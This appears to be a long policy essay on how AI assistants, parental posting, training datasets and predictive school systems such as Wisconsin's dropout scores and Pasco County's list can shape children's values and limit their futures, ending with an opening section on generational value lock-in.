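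Relatives can also act on an outdated idea of a child. A grandmother may give horse books for years after the girl has lost interest, but she will probably notice the girl's disappointment when she opens one. The girl also knows what her grandmother thinks of her and can argue about it, but she may not know what the assistant has stored about her.

In Tomašev and colleagues' model, such an assistant also slows change in the user, which gives researchers a reason to look for the effect in children. But an assistant's memory can also help a child, for example by letting it remind a discouraged fourteen-year-old that she used to find fractions impossible and can now do them easily.

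Parents who link their account to a teenager's ChatGPT account can turn off its memory. A less drastic option would be to show the teenager what the assistant has recorded about them and occasionally ask what is out of date.

### One adviser in place of several

In September 2026, Kim Astor, Gustaf Gredebäck and two colleagues published an experiment in which children chose whether to ask a parent or ChatGPT. SmarterArticles' *Mum or the Machine* (2026) describes it in detail. After registering their plans, the researchers tested 35 six-year-olds and 35 eight-year-olds at Uppsala University in Sweden. Each child could phone a parent in a nearby room or use ChatGPT's voice mode on a tablet. For each of 21 questions, the child picked one of the two, and only that one answered.

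Seven questions were about facts, such as the distance to the moon. Seven were about the child's own life, such as their first word. The other seven were about understanding people, such as what it means if someone looks at you a lot but says nothing. The researchers scored each set from −7, if the child always asked the parent, to +7, if the child always asked ChatGPT. The table gives the average scores, with the implied number of questions out of seven that went to ChatGPT in brackets.

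| Questions about | Six-year-olds | Eight-year-olds |
|---|---|---|
| Facts | +2.23 (4.6) | +2.09 (4.5) |
| Other people | +2.74 (4.9) | +2.83 (4.9) |
| The child's own life | −2.60 (2.2) | −4.26 (1.4) |

Astor and colleagues expected children to prefer ChatGPT for facts and parents for personal matters, but did not predict whom they would prefer to ask about other people. The children asked ChatGPT about people at least as readily as about the moon. This result matters most for values because an adult who explains why a classmate has gone quiet also teaches a child what to notice, when to forgive and whom to blame, and a chatbot's explanation may do the same.

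Of the 70 children, 82% said that ChatGPT could make mistakes, including 94% of the eight-year-olds. Yet only one of the 35 eight-year-olds said that their parent knew more than ChatGPT. One child explained, "The AI knows more about everything, but my mom knows more about me."

The experiment has several limits, most of which the researchers acknowledge. They used one AI system in one Swedish university city, and tested the two age groups at different times. Each child chatted with ChatGPT for about five minutes before the questions began, and the researchers had given it the child's name and interests. Some children may have chosen ChatGPT because it was new, but nobody asked them for their reasons. The personal questions were about the past, so we can't tell whom a child would ask about her future, such as whether to give up the violin.

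Children may prefer to ask a voice assistant without being more likely to believe its answers. *How Do Children Evaluate Scientific Explanations Provided by Digital Voice Assistants* describes an earlier study of about 30 children aged five and six, who preferred to ask an Amazon Echo about obscure animals but were no more likely to accept its answers than a person's. In an experiment described in PsyPost's *Young children are more likely to trust information from robots over humans*, children put more trust in whichever agent had been accurate earlier. Still, children do seem to form a general preference early. Girouard and Gelman report in the Joan Ganz Cooney Center's *Children's Trust in Technology* (2026) that by age seven, children say they would rather get facts from a smart device than from a teacher, parent or friend.

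Most older children still seem to ask people for advice as well as AI. *For kids, AI is as good as mom and dad* (O'Sullivan, 2026) reports on a survey of about 20,000 students aged 11 to 18 by Social Warning, an Italian group. When they had a doubt, 58.6% turned to their parents, 57% to AI and 50.3% to friends, but only 9% to teachers. The article gives these figures second-hand, so they may not be exact.

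A child's advisers usually disagree. If a girl asks her mother, her aunt and her best friend whether to forgive someone, she may get three answers and have to decide which reasons she finds convincing. A chatbot can list three views in a single reply, but it selects the views and determines how attractive each one sounds.

### Measuring a change in values

People can ask a chatbot for advice without adopting its values. The strongest evidence that AI can change what people do comes from adults. Children of the Digital Age describes two experiments, published in October 2026, in which 14,779 British adults talked to an AI system for about seven minutes on average. The researchers measured real decisions, including whether people signed petitions and how they divided charitable donations, and concluded that AI could persuade people to take political action. Adults in Vollmer's 2018 study resisted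 the influence of robots, but the newer results make that finding much less reassuring.

We can't assume these findings apply to children. A ten-year-old may be easier to persuade because she knows less, or she may lose interest after two minutes. Someone can also sign a petition without any lasting change in what she cares about.

Researchers who study children consider the long-term effects an open question. Children and Screens' *AI companions and kids* quotes a Common Sense Media researcher who thinks it unrealistic to expect companions to replace human relationships for most teenagers. She asks instead which skills children might fail to develop, and which of their expectations might become distorted, when they have artificial relationships during a formative period. *Mapping the Parasocial AI Market* (2025) recommended that researchers follow users over time through interviews, donated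 data and controlled experiments.

So many children already use chatbots that researchers would struggle to find a comparison group that never does. They could instead randomly vary how an assistant behaves, giving half the children one that tends to agree and the other half one that asks what their friends and parents think. They would need to give both groups a standard questionnaire about values several times each year, since Keswani and colleagues found that even adults often contradict themselves within two weeks. Even a clear difference between the groups would not show which had developed better.

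### What children can gain

A chatbot may tell a child about ways of life that nobody around her has mentioned. Justice Douglas worried that an Amish child might want to be an oceanographer, and such a child could now ask a chatbot what oceanographers do. A boy who doubts his family's religion, or a girl who thinks she may be gay, can ask it questions that would be risky to ask at home. *Young people trust AI more than the people in their lives* (Werdmuller, 2026) discusses American research by the Knight Foundation and Ipsos, in which 48% of high-school-age chatbot users felt freer to speak to chatbots than to people in their lives. The title refers to trust, but the figure measures only how free users felt to speak.

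Some children get little conversation. Nautilus' *When Kids Talk to Machines* notes that affluent parents tend to have more time to talk with their children for the sake of talking. An app that discussed a bedtime story at a child's own level might give other children some of what they miss. But AI could widen the gap if only richer children get the good tools. According to Sage Education's *Kids and AI* (2025), research by the Alan Turing Institute and LEGO found that half of British children in private schools had tried AI, compared with less than a fifth in state schools. Pupils who need extra help with learning were especially keen on AI.

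An autistic teenager may find it easier to rehearse a difficult conversation with an AI that never gets impatient, but the test is whether the teenager then has the conversation with a person. LM Lamplighter reports that 40% of the young American AI users in the Common Sense Media survey had practised conversations or social skills with AI. The American Institute for Boys and Men (AIBM, 2025) hopes that companions will give boys such practice and relieve loneliness, but fears that they will displace friendships.

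The children who could gain most from AI companions may also be the easiest to influence. A lonely child benefits more from a patient listener but has fewer people to contradict what the AI says. Therapists are in short supply, yet Powell (2026), in *Mental health chatbots for kids?*, reports that 76% of parents surveyed were less than comfortable with mental health chatbots for children. Their caution is reasonable, but it doesn't solve the shortage of therapists.

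### Developers' rules

Minimum ages are the simplest limit. Axios' *Study zeroes in on AI's youngest users* (March 2025) reported that users had to be at least 13 for ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Meta AI, and 18 for Anthropic's Claude. Google later began offering Gemini to younger children through parent-supervised accounts. Character.AI, a popular companion service, barred under-18s from open-ended chats in November 2025, after families had sued it over teenagers' deaths.

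OpenAI has written principles for how its models should treat teenagers. In Newswav's *Should parents worry about their children using AI?*, the company says it trains the models to encourage teenagers to seek support from a parent, guardian or professional when appropriate. Under the principles, models should also put teenagers' safety first and treat them neither as small children nor as adults. The advice to involve other people is the most useful part for teenagers' values, because it discourages them from relying on a single adviser.

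Common Sense Media tested ChatGPT for Teens, which OpenAI released in August 2026. Song (2026), writing in Korean for the news site Wikitree, reports that the product blocked sexual role-play but that its alerts to parents rarely went off, and that the testers advised teenagers not to use it. OpenAI objected to the test method because the link between a parent's account and a child's takes some hours to become active.

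*Parents in UAE reveal what their teens ask AI* (Khaleej Times, 2026) describes Meta's Insights tool, which shows parents the general topics their teenager has discussed with Meta's AI in the past seven days, but not the conversations. This is a sensible compromise for topics like homework and celebrities. But if a boy doubts his family's religion, the topic alone may reveal his doubts, and he may stop asking. A tool that gives parents more control can therefore reduce a child's chance to think for himself, and this conflict grows as the child matures.

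### Laws and guidance

California's law on companion chatbots, SB 243, took effect in January 2026. It covers systems that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations. Operators must have a procedure for handling talk of suicide, including referral to crisis services. If they know a user is a minor, they must also tell her that she is talking to AI and, at least every three hours, remind her of this and suggest a break. They must take reasonable steps to prevent the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images or suggesting that she take part in sexual acts. People harmed by a violation can sue.

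Most of this protects children's physical and sexual safety. The reminders are also meant to protect their judgment, but many children already know they are talking to a machine. Knowing this didn't stop the Uppsala children from preferring one. Şahin suggests reminding children that AI is a "tool", but also cites a 2026 paper by Laestadius and Campos-Castillo that warns against such reminders. An isolated child may be distressed to hear every three hours that her only confidant isn't real. An early draft of SB 243 would also have restricted unpredictable rewards that keep users coming back, but legislators removed this restriction.

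A second California bill, AB 1064, would have barred companies from offering children a companion chatbot that could foreseeably put validating the child's beliefs and desires ahead of accuracy or the child's safety. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in October 2025 because he thought its broad restrictions might lead to a total ban for minors. His concern was reasonable, because no developer could guarantee that a chatbot would never flatter a child. A rule requiring developers to measure flattery and keep it below some level would have been easier to meet.

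New York's AI companion law, in force since November 2025, covers users of any age. It requires a procedure for users who mention suicide and regular reminders that the companion is not human. In Australia, industry codes that took effect in March 2026 require companion services to keep sexual and self-harm content from children.

Whether British law covers a chatbot depends partly on how the chatbot works. Ofcom's *AI chatbots and online regulation* explains that the Online Safety Act does not cover a chatbot if people can interact only with the chatbot, it does not search multiple websites or databases, and it cannot generate pornography. A child could therefore regularly confide in a companion that the Act does not cover. SCL's *Ofcom investigates AI companion chatbot service* (2026) reports that Ofcom's investigation of the companion company Novi concerned age checks for pornography.

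The British government has since consulted on age limits for services including AI chatbots (DSIT, *Summary of evidence document*, 2026). In June 2026 it announced a plan to ban "romantic companion" chatbots for under-18s. McStay objects that this treats romance as the danger, although teenagers mostly use ChatGPT as a confidant. The ban could protect a fifteen-year-old from a romantic chatbot without changing the assistant he asks about everything else.

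The European Union's AI Act comes closer to addressing the problem of unformed values. Since February 2025, Article 5 has prohibited AI systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or social or economic situation. The ban applies if the system's aim or effect is to materially distort someone's behaviour in a way that causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. Because the effect alone can be enough, regulators don't have to prove that a company meant to manipulate children.

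But each part of this test misses some cases. The ban might well apply if a companion made a lonely girl so dependent that she stopped going to school. It might not apply if an assistant gave her a lasting preference for its maker's products, because she could be acting as she wished and suffer no obvious harm. The Bennett School of Public Policy (2025) argues more generally that British and European law was not designed for emotional bonds with AI.

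UNICEF's *Guidance on AI and Children*, revised in December 2025, has the broadest aims but is not binding. Its ten requirements for governments and companies include safety and privacy, as well as children's development, inclusion and preparation for a world with AI. It treats children as people with a claim to use AI well, not only as people in danger from it.

| Rule | The child's developing judgment | Parents' control | Physical and sexual safety |
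|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's rules for teenagers | Partly, by encouraging them to talk to other people | Yes, through linked accounts | Yes |
| Meta's Insights | No, and it may discourage private questions | Yes | Only if a parent acts on a topic |
| California's SB 243 | Slightly, through reminders | Hardly | Yes |
| EU AI Act, Article 5 | Only where distorted behaviour is likely to cause significant harm | No | Yes, against serious exploitation |
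| Britain's planned ban | Only against romantic attachment | No | Partly |
| UNICEF's guidance | Yes, but it is not binding | Partly | Yes, but it is not binding |

### What a ban would cost

Legislators find it easier to write rules about safety than about judgment, because people agree that a chatbot should not encourage suicide but disagree about what well-formed values look like. A state that tried to enforce one set of values would face Feinberg's objection to governments that add their own influence. Keeping children away from chatbots altogether may seem to avoid the disagreement over values.

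Keeping children from using AI also shapes their values. Children who can't use it until they are eighteen will go on learning from family, school and whatever videos they watch, and for some children these are poor influences. They may also reach adulthood with little practice in questioning AI that sounds fluent and confident. One in eight British child users told Internet Matters that they had nobody else to talk to, and a ban would take away the chatbot without giving them anyone to talk to instead.

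How much a child loses by waiting depends on her age and on what she wants to use. A five-year-old loses little by not having a talking toy that says it loves her, since her parents can still let her have one later. A fifteen-year-old with questions that nobody at home will answer may go years without answers. This suggests restricting particular features by age, starting with declarations of affection, long-term memory and prompts to come back, while still letting children ask questions. Children of the Digital Age makes a similar point about schools, which might approve a chatbot for practising vocabulary without approving the role-play that the same account allows at home.

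The ten-year-old's parents could let her use an assistant with its memory off, at the kitchen table, for homework and anything she is curious about. If she asks whether she should give up the violin, it can help her work out what she dislikes about playing and suggest she talk to her teacher and a friend who has already quit playing. At fourteen she should be able to ask some questions without her parents seeing the topics.

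## How can records and predictions made in childhood limit the adult?

A fourteen-year-old can correct an assistant that still recommends horse books, but much of the information about her childhood is stored where she can't reach it. Suppose her parents posted a video of her crying after a violin exam when she was ten, and her school bought software that rated her unlikely to finish her education. The video is a record, which may not affect her for twenty years and then embarrass her in front of a colleague by revealing something she would rather have kept private. The rating is a prediction, which can affect her straight away. If her teachers believe it, they may put her in easier classes, and those classes will have helped shape the adult who later objects to the rating.

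If her parents take down the video when she is eighteen, that may still spare her the embarrassment, but deleting the school's rating then won't change the education she has already had.

### What parents post

Parents make many of the first public records of a child, sometimes starting with an ultrasound picture. This is usually called "sharenting". *Health Sharenting and a Child's Right to Privacy* (Whelan, 2026) examines posts about children's illnesses. One example is an eight-year-old American girl whose eating disorder makes her afraid of many foods. Her mother noticed that the girl would try new foods if she could film herself for her doctor, and opened an Instagram account to share the videos with family and friends. The account now has 1.5 million followers, sponsored posts and a shop that sells sweatshirts.

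Messages from people with the same disorder make the girl feel less alone, and strangers thank her mother for making the disorder better known. But at eight she can't know whether she will want employers or boyfriends to be able to watch her cry over a yogurt.

Sziron and Hildt (2018), in *Digital Media, the Right to an Open Future, and Children 0–5*, apply Feinberg's idea of rights-in-trust to the digital footprints of children under six. Children this young can't judge the consequences of what they or their parents put online, so Sziron and Hildt want strict privacy settings by default, careful consent by parents, and a way to delete information later. They also acknowledge, following Millum, that digital technology may never affect a child enough to significantly violate her right to an open future.

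The doubt seems fair for most baby pictures. But Feinberg's idea works better for medical information than it did for music lessons, because publishing a grown woman's psychiatric history without her consent would wrong her. If her parents publish it when she is eight, they take away the same choice about who knows, and she can't fully recover it by objecting at eighteen. As with genetic tests, adults differ. Some talk freely about their illnesses and others tell nobody, but both would want to decide for themselves.

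Parents have a claim here too, since a child's illness also affects her mother's life, and the mother may badly need advice. Whelan proposes a "presumption of privacy" between parent and child, which leaves room for such reasons. But a mother can usually get advice in a closed group without naming her daughter or showing the girl's face. This is also a good case for quasi-option value, because the family loses little by keeping the videos and letting the girl publish them herself when she is grown.

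### From a family blog to a trained model

Suppose a father posted a picture of his three-year-old on a blog in 2015 for her grandparents to see, with her name underneath. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (Hong, Hutson and colleagues, 2025) describes how such a picture can end up in an AI system's training data. A web archive copies the blog. Researchers building a dataset extract the picture's address and caption from the archive and publish them in a table with many others. Other people use the table to download the pictures, and some train models on them.

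Hong and colleagues examined a table of this kind called CommonPool, which lists 12.8 billion pictures from web snapshots taken between 2014 and 2022 and has been downloaded more than two million times. In a random 0.1% sample, they found children's passports and birth certificates, and a picture of an unconscious child in a hospital bed with a caption giving the child's full name and condition. Many of these came from news articles and blogs, so the parents may well have agreed to publication, but presumably not to use in a training set. CommonPool's makers had added software to blur faces, but Hong and colleagues estimate that it missed at least 100 million faces, and anyone downloading the pictures can turn the blurring off.

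If the father now deletes his blog, people who use the table later will get an error message instead of the picture. By April 2025, 21.4% of the addresses in the sample no longer worked. But the caption with his daughter's name stays in the table, people who already downloaded the picture still have it, and another website may have reposted it.

Human Rights Watch's *720 Australian and Brazilian Children Better Protected from AI Misuse* (2024) reports that researchers found photographs of 362 Australian and 358 Brazilian children in a similar dataset run by LAION, a German non-profit organisation, after checking less than 0.0001% of it. LAION removed those photographs from its next release, but models trained on the earlier version keep whatever they learned from it. People have also used such models to make sexual images of other children, so a photograph of one child may contribute to the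 harm of another.

Human Rights Watch (2024) also reports LAION's view that children and their guardians were responsible for removing the pictures from the internet, and that removal was the most effective protection. But a child who doesn't know that a picture exists can't act to remove it.

A chatbot's developer already has a child's conversations with it, so they can enter training data more directly than photographs from the web. Whether they do depends on the company's terms and the account's settings, which few children read. It is also harder to check afterwards whether the conversations were used, because companies' collections are private. Human Rights Watch could find the photographs only because LAION's dataset was open to inspection.

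### Can a model forget her?

Removing a girl's data from a trained model is harder than removing her address from a customer database, where a company can delete one entry. Each training example slightly changes many of the model's billions of numbers, and later examples change them again, so no single entry holds her data. The surest way to remove its influence is to train a new model from the beginning without it, which costs far too much to do for every request.

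Machine unlearning is the attempt to get the same result more cheaply by modifying the existing model. In symbols, the aim is

$$\mathcal{U}(\theta, D_f) \approx \mathcal{A}(D \setminus D_f)$$

where D is the training data, D<sub>f</sub> is the part to forget, θ is the existing model, 𝒜 is the original training procedure and 𝒰 is the unlearning method. The modified model should be practically indistinguishable from one that never had the data. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, argue that researchers should use the term only for this, because many methods that go by the name merely stop a model from giving certain answers.

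If the company has only suppressed the girl's address, the model may refuse to give it to a casual user while someone more determined can still extract it. Hu, Tian and colleagues (2026) tested this in *On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models*, using 400 invented people, each with a year of birth, blood type, postcode and social insurance number. They trained a model to memorise these details, then used five existing methods to make it forget some of them. After one method, the model produced nonsense when asked directly for the postcodes, but the researchers could still recover up to 97% of them.

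They had full access to the inside of the model, which ordinary users of a commercial chatbot don't have. But anyone can have that access to a model whose developer publishes its weights, and the developer can't make people who have downloaded those weights install a corrected version.

Even a company that does delete her data may be unable to prove it. *Widen the Gap, Hide the Gap* (Tiwary, Srivastava and A.P., 2026) sets four requirements for an unlearning method. It should remove the data, leave the model's other knowledge intact, and give the company evidence of the removal. It should also keep outsiders from learning that anyone requested the removal, since a model that behaves oddly only when asked about one woman makes it look as if she had something to hide. The paper tested eleven methods, and none met all four requirements. One removed the data and preserved the model's other knowledge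 but left traces that outsiders could detect, while several others hid the removal well but damaged the model's other knowledge.

Tiwary and colleagues add two steps, which improved most of the scores. In the second step, the original model still drafts each answer, and a filter rejects drafts that contain the material to be forgotten. By Yoon and colleagues' definition, this looks like suppression, because the company keeps and uses a model trained on the girl's data. The evidence of removal is also a statistic that the company calculates from its own two models, so she would still have to trust the company.

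Removing information from the model is often not enough. Xu, Du and colleagues (2026) point out in *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* that an assistant may also hold it in long-term memory, a search index, temporary stores and the records of tools it has used. Clearing the model leaves these copies in place, and any of them can put the information back into use after the next update. A company that wants to honour her request has to trace where the information went, clear each copy, and check again later.

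### When the assistant makes the record

An assistant that acts for a family also creates records. Suppose the ten-year-old's parents ask their assistant to enrol her in a summer orchestra course. The form requires her name, her age and a parent's telephone number, and has optional boxes for health conditions, religion and permission to use photographs. An assistant built to complete forms thoroughly could fill in every box from the family's emails. If it compares five courses and registers her interest in each, five organisations will have records of her asthma and her church, though her parents would never have posted either online.

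Applications can also misstate what she values. Asked on a scholarship form why she loves music, an assistant can easily write that she has wanted to be a violinist since she was four, when she actually likes the violin about as much as football. The organisers then have a record of a settled ambition she does not hold. If they believe it, they may treat her as a future professional and give her less room to find out whether she wants to be one. Parents have long exaggerated on such forms, but an assistant can send the same exaggeration to thirty organisations in an afternoon.

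An assistant should therefore leave optional boxes on forms empty unless a parent asks it to fill them, and refuse permission for publicity by default. On applications, it should describe what the girl has done and enjoys now. It should also keep a list of everyone it has sent her information to, so that she can take over the list when she is older and know whom to ask for deletion. Because the list is sensitive, it should stay with the family and out of company marketing databases. Xu and colleagues note that an outside organisation's reply saying it has deleted something does not prove that it has.

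### What the law lets her delete

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right to have their data erased in certain circumstances. One ground covers data that online services collected from children, and the regulation's preamble makes clear that people can still rely on it as adults. This ground suits people who have changed their minds since childhood, because they don't need to show that the service did anything wrong.

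The right has exceptions for freedom of expression and some kinds of research. A company that made her data public must take reasonable steps to tell others who are using it that she wants it erased, but it doesn't have to find every copy. The regulation doesn't cover purely household activity, such as a private family chat, but it can cover public posts. In 2020 a Dutch court ordered a grandmother to remove pictures of her grandchildren from social media after their mother complained. The right is also harder to apply to AI models, because European regulators decide case by case whether a trained model still contains personal data.

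The main American rule, under the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act, covers children under thirteen. The Federal Trade Commission amended it in 2025 and gave most companies until April 2026 to comply. Companies may no longer keep children's data indefinitely, and they need separate permission from parents to disclose it for purposes the service doesn't require. The commission counts training AI as such a purpose. These changes are improvements, since data that a company has deleted can't leak or be used to train later models.

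But the rule applies to information collected from children, so it doesn't cover what a father writes about his daughter on his own blog. Hong and colleagues found that nobody looking at a scraped dataset could tell whether information had been collected from a child or posted by a parent. The rule also gives only parents the power to demand deletion, so a woman of twenty can't use it to remove records of her own childhood. State privacy laws may help her less than she expects. California's and Oregon's exempt much "publicly available" information, which could include a picture her parents posted publicly.

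Some states have begun to regulate parents directly. Under laws that took effect in 2025, adults in Utah and Minnesota can ask for the removal of online content that featured them as children. Lawmakers wrote these laws mainly for families who earn money from their videos, so the laws would suit the girl with 1.5 million followers better than the daughter whose parent overshares without being paid. Neither state can recall copies that strangers have saved.

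While a child is young, her parents usually exercise her rights for her. If they posted a video of her, they are the people least likely to ask for its removal.

### Wisconsin's dropout scores

All these laws mainly cover existing information that somebody might see. A prediction can do harm even if only a few officials see it and every fact behind it is true.

In 2012 Wisconsin's education department launched the Dropout Early Warning System, which estimated how likely each public middle-school pupil was to finish high school on time. It used more than 40 pieces of information, including test scores, race, gender, family income and the size of the school. Every year the department trained new models on data from earlier pupils whose graduation results it knew. Counsellors mostly used the scores to decide which new ninth-graders to help first.

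*Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) compared the predictions for roughly 215,000 eighth-graders with what later happened to the students.

| Label | Share of pupils | Graduated on time |
|---|---|---|
| High risk | about 11% | just under 70% |
| Moderate risk | about 6% | 83% |
| Low risk | about 83% | nearly 97% |

The system ranked pupils well. But out of every 1,000 pupils, about 110 received the high-risk label, and about 75 of those graduated on time. Of the pupils who did not graduate on time, about 35 had the high-risk label and about 25 had the low-risk label. So a prediction can help a state decide where to send tutors but still give a teacher a poor description of an individual child.

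The scores also differed between groups of pupils with the same real chance of graduating on time. When that chance was 80%, White pupils had scores of around 35% and others around 60%. A school that helped the lowest scorers first would have helped White pupils before classmates who needed it just as much. If the label brought stigma and no help, it would have been White pupils who were harmed.

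To test whether the label helped pupils, Perdomo and colleagues compared those just above and just below the cutoff for high risk, who should be nearly alike except for the label. Those with the label were about 5 percentage points more likely to graduate on time. An increase of that size would be a large benefit, about the same as the gap between a school at the 35th percentile for graduation and one at the 85th. But the data were too noisy to rule out an effect of zero, with a 95% confidence interval from −2 to 12 points.

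The label might have achieved little for several reasons. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) reports that the state never prescribed how schools should act on the scores, and that nobody systematically recorded what help pupils received because of them. García Mathewson (2023), in *Dropout Risk System Under Scrutiny After The Markup Report*, writes that schools had not properly trained teachers to interpret the labels, and that some pupils found them stigmatising.

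Wisconsin may not have needed to score individual children. The state's school districts are so segregated that a pupil's school and district predicted dropout nearly as well as the full set of personal details. Five schools accounted for 10% of the state's dropouts. Perdomo and colleagues argue that sending help to whole schools would have raised graduation rates at least as much as targeting individual pupils, more cheaply, and without having to explain what an "individual probability of dropout" is. They warn against assuming that this holds in a place like New York City. Where it does hold, schools can give pupils extra help without creating records that say which of them will probably fail.

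The Wisconsin Department of Public Instruction paused the Dropout Early Warning System and withdrew its scores from schools on 12 October 2023 to explore tools better suited to staff and pupils. Its notice on *WISEdash for Districts Dropout Early Warning System (DEWS) Dashboards* tells districts to use local data in the meantime.

### Pasco County's list

Wisconsin meant its scores to bring help, but the sheriff's office in Pasco County, Florida, kept a list of 420 schoolchildren who, according to its own manual, might "fall into a life of crime". Bedi and McGrory (2020) reported in *Pasco's sheriff uses grades and abuse histories to label schoolchildren potential criminals* that the office combined school records with child-welfare files and its own police data, and rated children in 16 categories as on track, at risk, off track or critical. Getting a single D on a report card was enough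 for an "at risk" rating, as was missing three days of school in a quarter, having been abused or having a parent in prison.

The sheriff's office did not tell the children or their parents about the list. The schools superintendent and two head teachers did not know that the office was using school data in this way. The office replied that the list helped its school officers offer mentoring and resources, such as fishing trips and free clothes. It also objected to the children being described as potential criminals and mentioned other risks, such as self-harm. But its manual described them as likely criminals five times and did not mention the other risks. The manual also encouraged officers to use their relationships with pupils to find "the seeds of criminal activity".

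David Kennedy, a criminologist whose research the manual cited, told Bedi and McGrory that the link between childhood trauma and crime was far too weak to support predictions about individuals. He expected that the vast majority of children such a method picked out would never get into serious trouble.

In May 2021 the sheriff and the school board revised their data agreement. The sheriff denied that his office had ever used grades, attendance or discipline to mark a child as a future criminal (ClickOrlando, 2021). The PASCO Coalition (2021), a campaign group, had demanded that the district end the data sharing and permanently erase any list of children marked in this way. According to an opinion article in the Tampa Bay Times, *'Predictive policing' continues in Pasco's school; it's been amended, not ended*, the sheriff still had considerable access to pupils' records.

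A separate programme, in which deputies repeatedly visited the homes of people the office expected to offend, some of them under eighteen, ended more clearly. The Fund for Investigative Journalism's *Tampa area sheriff drops controversial intelligence program* reports court filings in which the office said it had stopped. In December 2024 the sheriff settled a lawsuit over the visits and admitted that they had violated the Constitution in three ways, according to *Case Closed* (Wilson, 2024), written on behalf of the lawyers who sued. The settlement did not cover the school list. A federal agreement with the school district on the discipline of disabled pupils did not directly address the sheriff's predictions either, according to the Southern Poverty Law Center's *P.A.S.C.O. Coalition Responds to Settlement Agreement*. It remains unclear whether anyone has erased the children's names from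 the list.

### How a prediction can come true

A lawyer whom Bedi and McGrory interviewed feared a "circular effect" in Pasco County, in which officers would watch the listed children more closely and so find more to punish them for. This can happen even if the list doesn't change how the children behave.

Suppose two boys each break a school rule ten times a year, and one of them is on the list because his father went to prison. Each year the school officer notices six of that boy's offences but only two of the other's, so after three years their files show 18 offences and 6. Anyone who checks the list against the files will conclude that it picked out the right boy, and if the office uses recorded offences to update the list, he will stay on it.

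Predictions can also change what children do. A boy whom officers question every week may start to avoid school. A girl who learns that she is "off track" may decide that college is not for her, and later sincerely not want to go. Because her values were still forming when she learned of the prediction, it helped shape them.

Perdomo and colleagues argue that a good warning should be a "self-negating" prophecy, since the point of telling a school that a pupil may drop out is to prevent it. This makes accuracy a misleading test. Suppose a system correctly predicts that each of 100 pupils has a 30% chance of dropping out. If the label brings effective help and only 20 drop out, the predicted risk looks too high. If the label discourages them and 40 drop out, it looks too low, and a state that retrains its model on the results will give similar pupils even worse scores. Wisconsin's scores did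 underestimate pupils' chances of graduating, but a poorly calibrated model would produce the same pattern without helping anyone. The comparison of pupils on either side of the cutoff is therefore better evidence of whether the label helps than any measure of accuracy.

### When early knowledge helps

Schools still shouldn't ignore signs of trouble. A boy who has stopped attending needs somebody to notice, and a computer system may flag his absence before his teachers notice it. *Unpacking the "Black Box" of AI in Education* (2023) cites experimental evidence that early-warning systems can reduce chronic absence and course failure. But Perdomo and colleagues describe the same research, a trial in 73 schools with about 38,000 pupils, as showing only a small fall in chronic absence after a year and no effect on outcomes such as suspensions or low average grades.

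The case for prediction is stronger when someone can act on the cause without labeling the child. *Artificial Intelligence for Social Good* (2019) describes a system that the University of Chicago built with the city's health department to predict which children were at risk of lead poisoning, so that inspectors could remove lead paint from their homes before it harmed them. Nobody at school has to expect less of the child, and almost any adult she might become would be glad the lead was removed.

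Records can be valuable too. People who grew up in care sometimes apply for their childhood files because they have few photographs and no relatives who can explain what happened to them. The girl with the eating disorder may be proud of her videos at twenty, or want to show them to a daughter with the same problem. Deleting everything when she turns eighteen would make that choice for her, and so would publishing everything. Families and institutions can usually avoid both by letting only her decide whether to open the record, and by asking her before they destroy it.

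### What deletion can repair

Deletion works best on information that nobody has used yet. If the parents take down the exam video while only relatives have seen it, the colleague will probably never find it. If the orchestra course deletes her health form, a later data breach can't expose it. Once copies exist, deletion helps less. Removing her picture from a dataset keeps it out of models trained on the new version, but not out of models already trained on the old one, and a classmate may still remember what he watched.

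Erasing a prediction does little to undo the decisions people have already based on it. If a school kept a girl out of advanced mathematics at twelve because of a predictive score, she can have the score erased at twenty, but she still won't know the mathematics. She needs a second chance to learn it, which costs much more than erasing a file, and erasure laws don't provide one.

Deleting a child's record can also destroy evidence she needs later. The sheriff's office in Pasco County never told children that they were on its list. If it had erased the list, none of them could have shown that the list was why an officer kept stopping them. An institution that has secretly scored a child should therefore tell her what it did and give her a copy of the record before it deletes anything.

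Rights of erasure also help only people who want to use them. The woman who hates her exam video knows what she has lost, but the woman whose teachers steered her away from mathematics may have come to find it dull and see nothing to complain about. So the protection has to come earlier, when the school decides whether to make the prediction. The school could be required first to say what help a child with a low score would get, and to check whether scoring whole schools would work as well. If it still needs to score individual children, it could show each family the result and delete it at the end of the school year, before next year's teachers read it.

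## Could AI systems fix the values of later generations?

Decisions about AI in the next few years may affect the values that people born in 2100 grow up with, and those people can't complain to us. In the worst case, these decisions would cause value lock-in across a whole society. *Here Are The Pathways*, a post by a researcher who studies the problem, defines lock-in as lasting centuries or longer and traces the idea of AI lock-in to the philosopher Nick Bostrom in 2005.

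### What one generation owes the next

In a letter to James Madison dated 6 September 1789, Thomas Jefferson asked whether one generation has a right to bind another. He thought it self-evident that the earth belongs "in usufruct to the living", meaning that they may use it but not burden it for those who come next. He used a table of deaths to work out how long a generation's authority lasts. Half of the adults alive at any time would be dead in 18 years and 8 months, which he rounded to 19 years. After that, most of the people who had agreed to a debt, law or constitution would be dead, and enforcing it would be "an act of force and not of right".

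Jefferson expected the objection that later generations can repeal a law they dislike. He answered that repeal is much harder than it sounds, because representation is unequal, factions capture councils and bribery corrupts them. He concluded that a law that expires automatically is easier to control than one that has to be repealed.

His argument covers debts and laws, which people can resent. It is harder to apply to values. An expiry date protects people from rules they dislike, but if a law shapes how the next generation is raised so that they approve of it, they will pass it again when it expires.

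In *The Abolition of Man* (1943), the British writer and literary scholar C. S. Lewis imagined a generation that had learned enough about heredity, education and propaganda to make its descendants whatever it pleased. He thought this knowledge, which people tend to describe as humanity's growing power over nature, would leave everyone born afterwards weaker, however wonderful their machines, because an earlier generation would have settled how they used them. Even within that earlier generation, a few hundred planners would rule billions of people.

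Lewis did not object to teaching children values. Teachers had always passed on standards that they believed applied to themselves as well, like "old birds teaching young birds to fly". His planners stand outside all such standards because they are choosing which ones people will have. They can't ask what duty requires, since they must also decide whether people should keep a sense of duty. Feinberg found a similar circularity in the upbringing of a single child.

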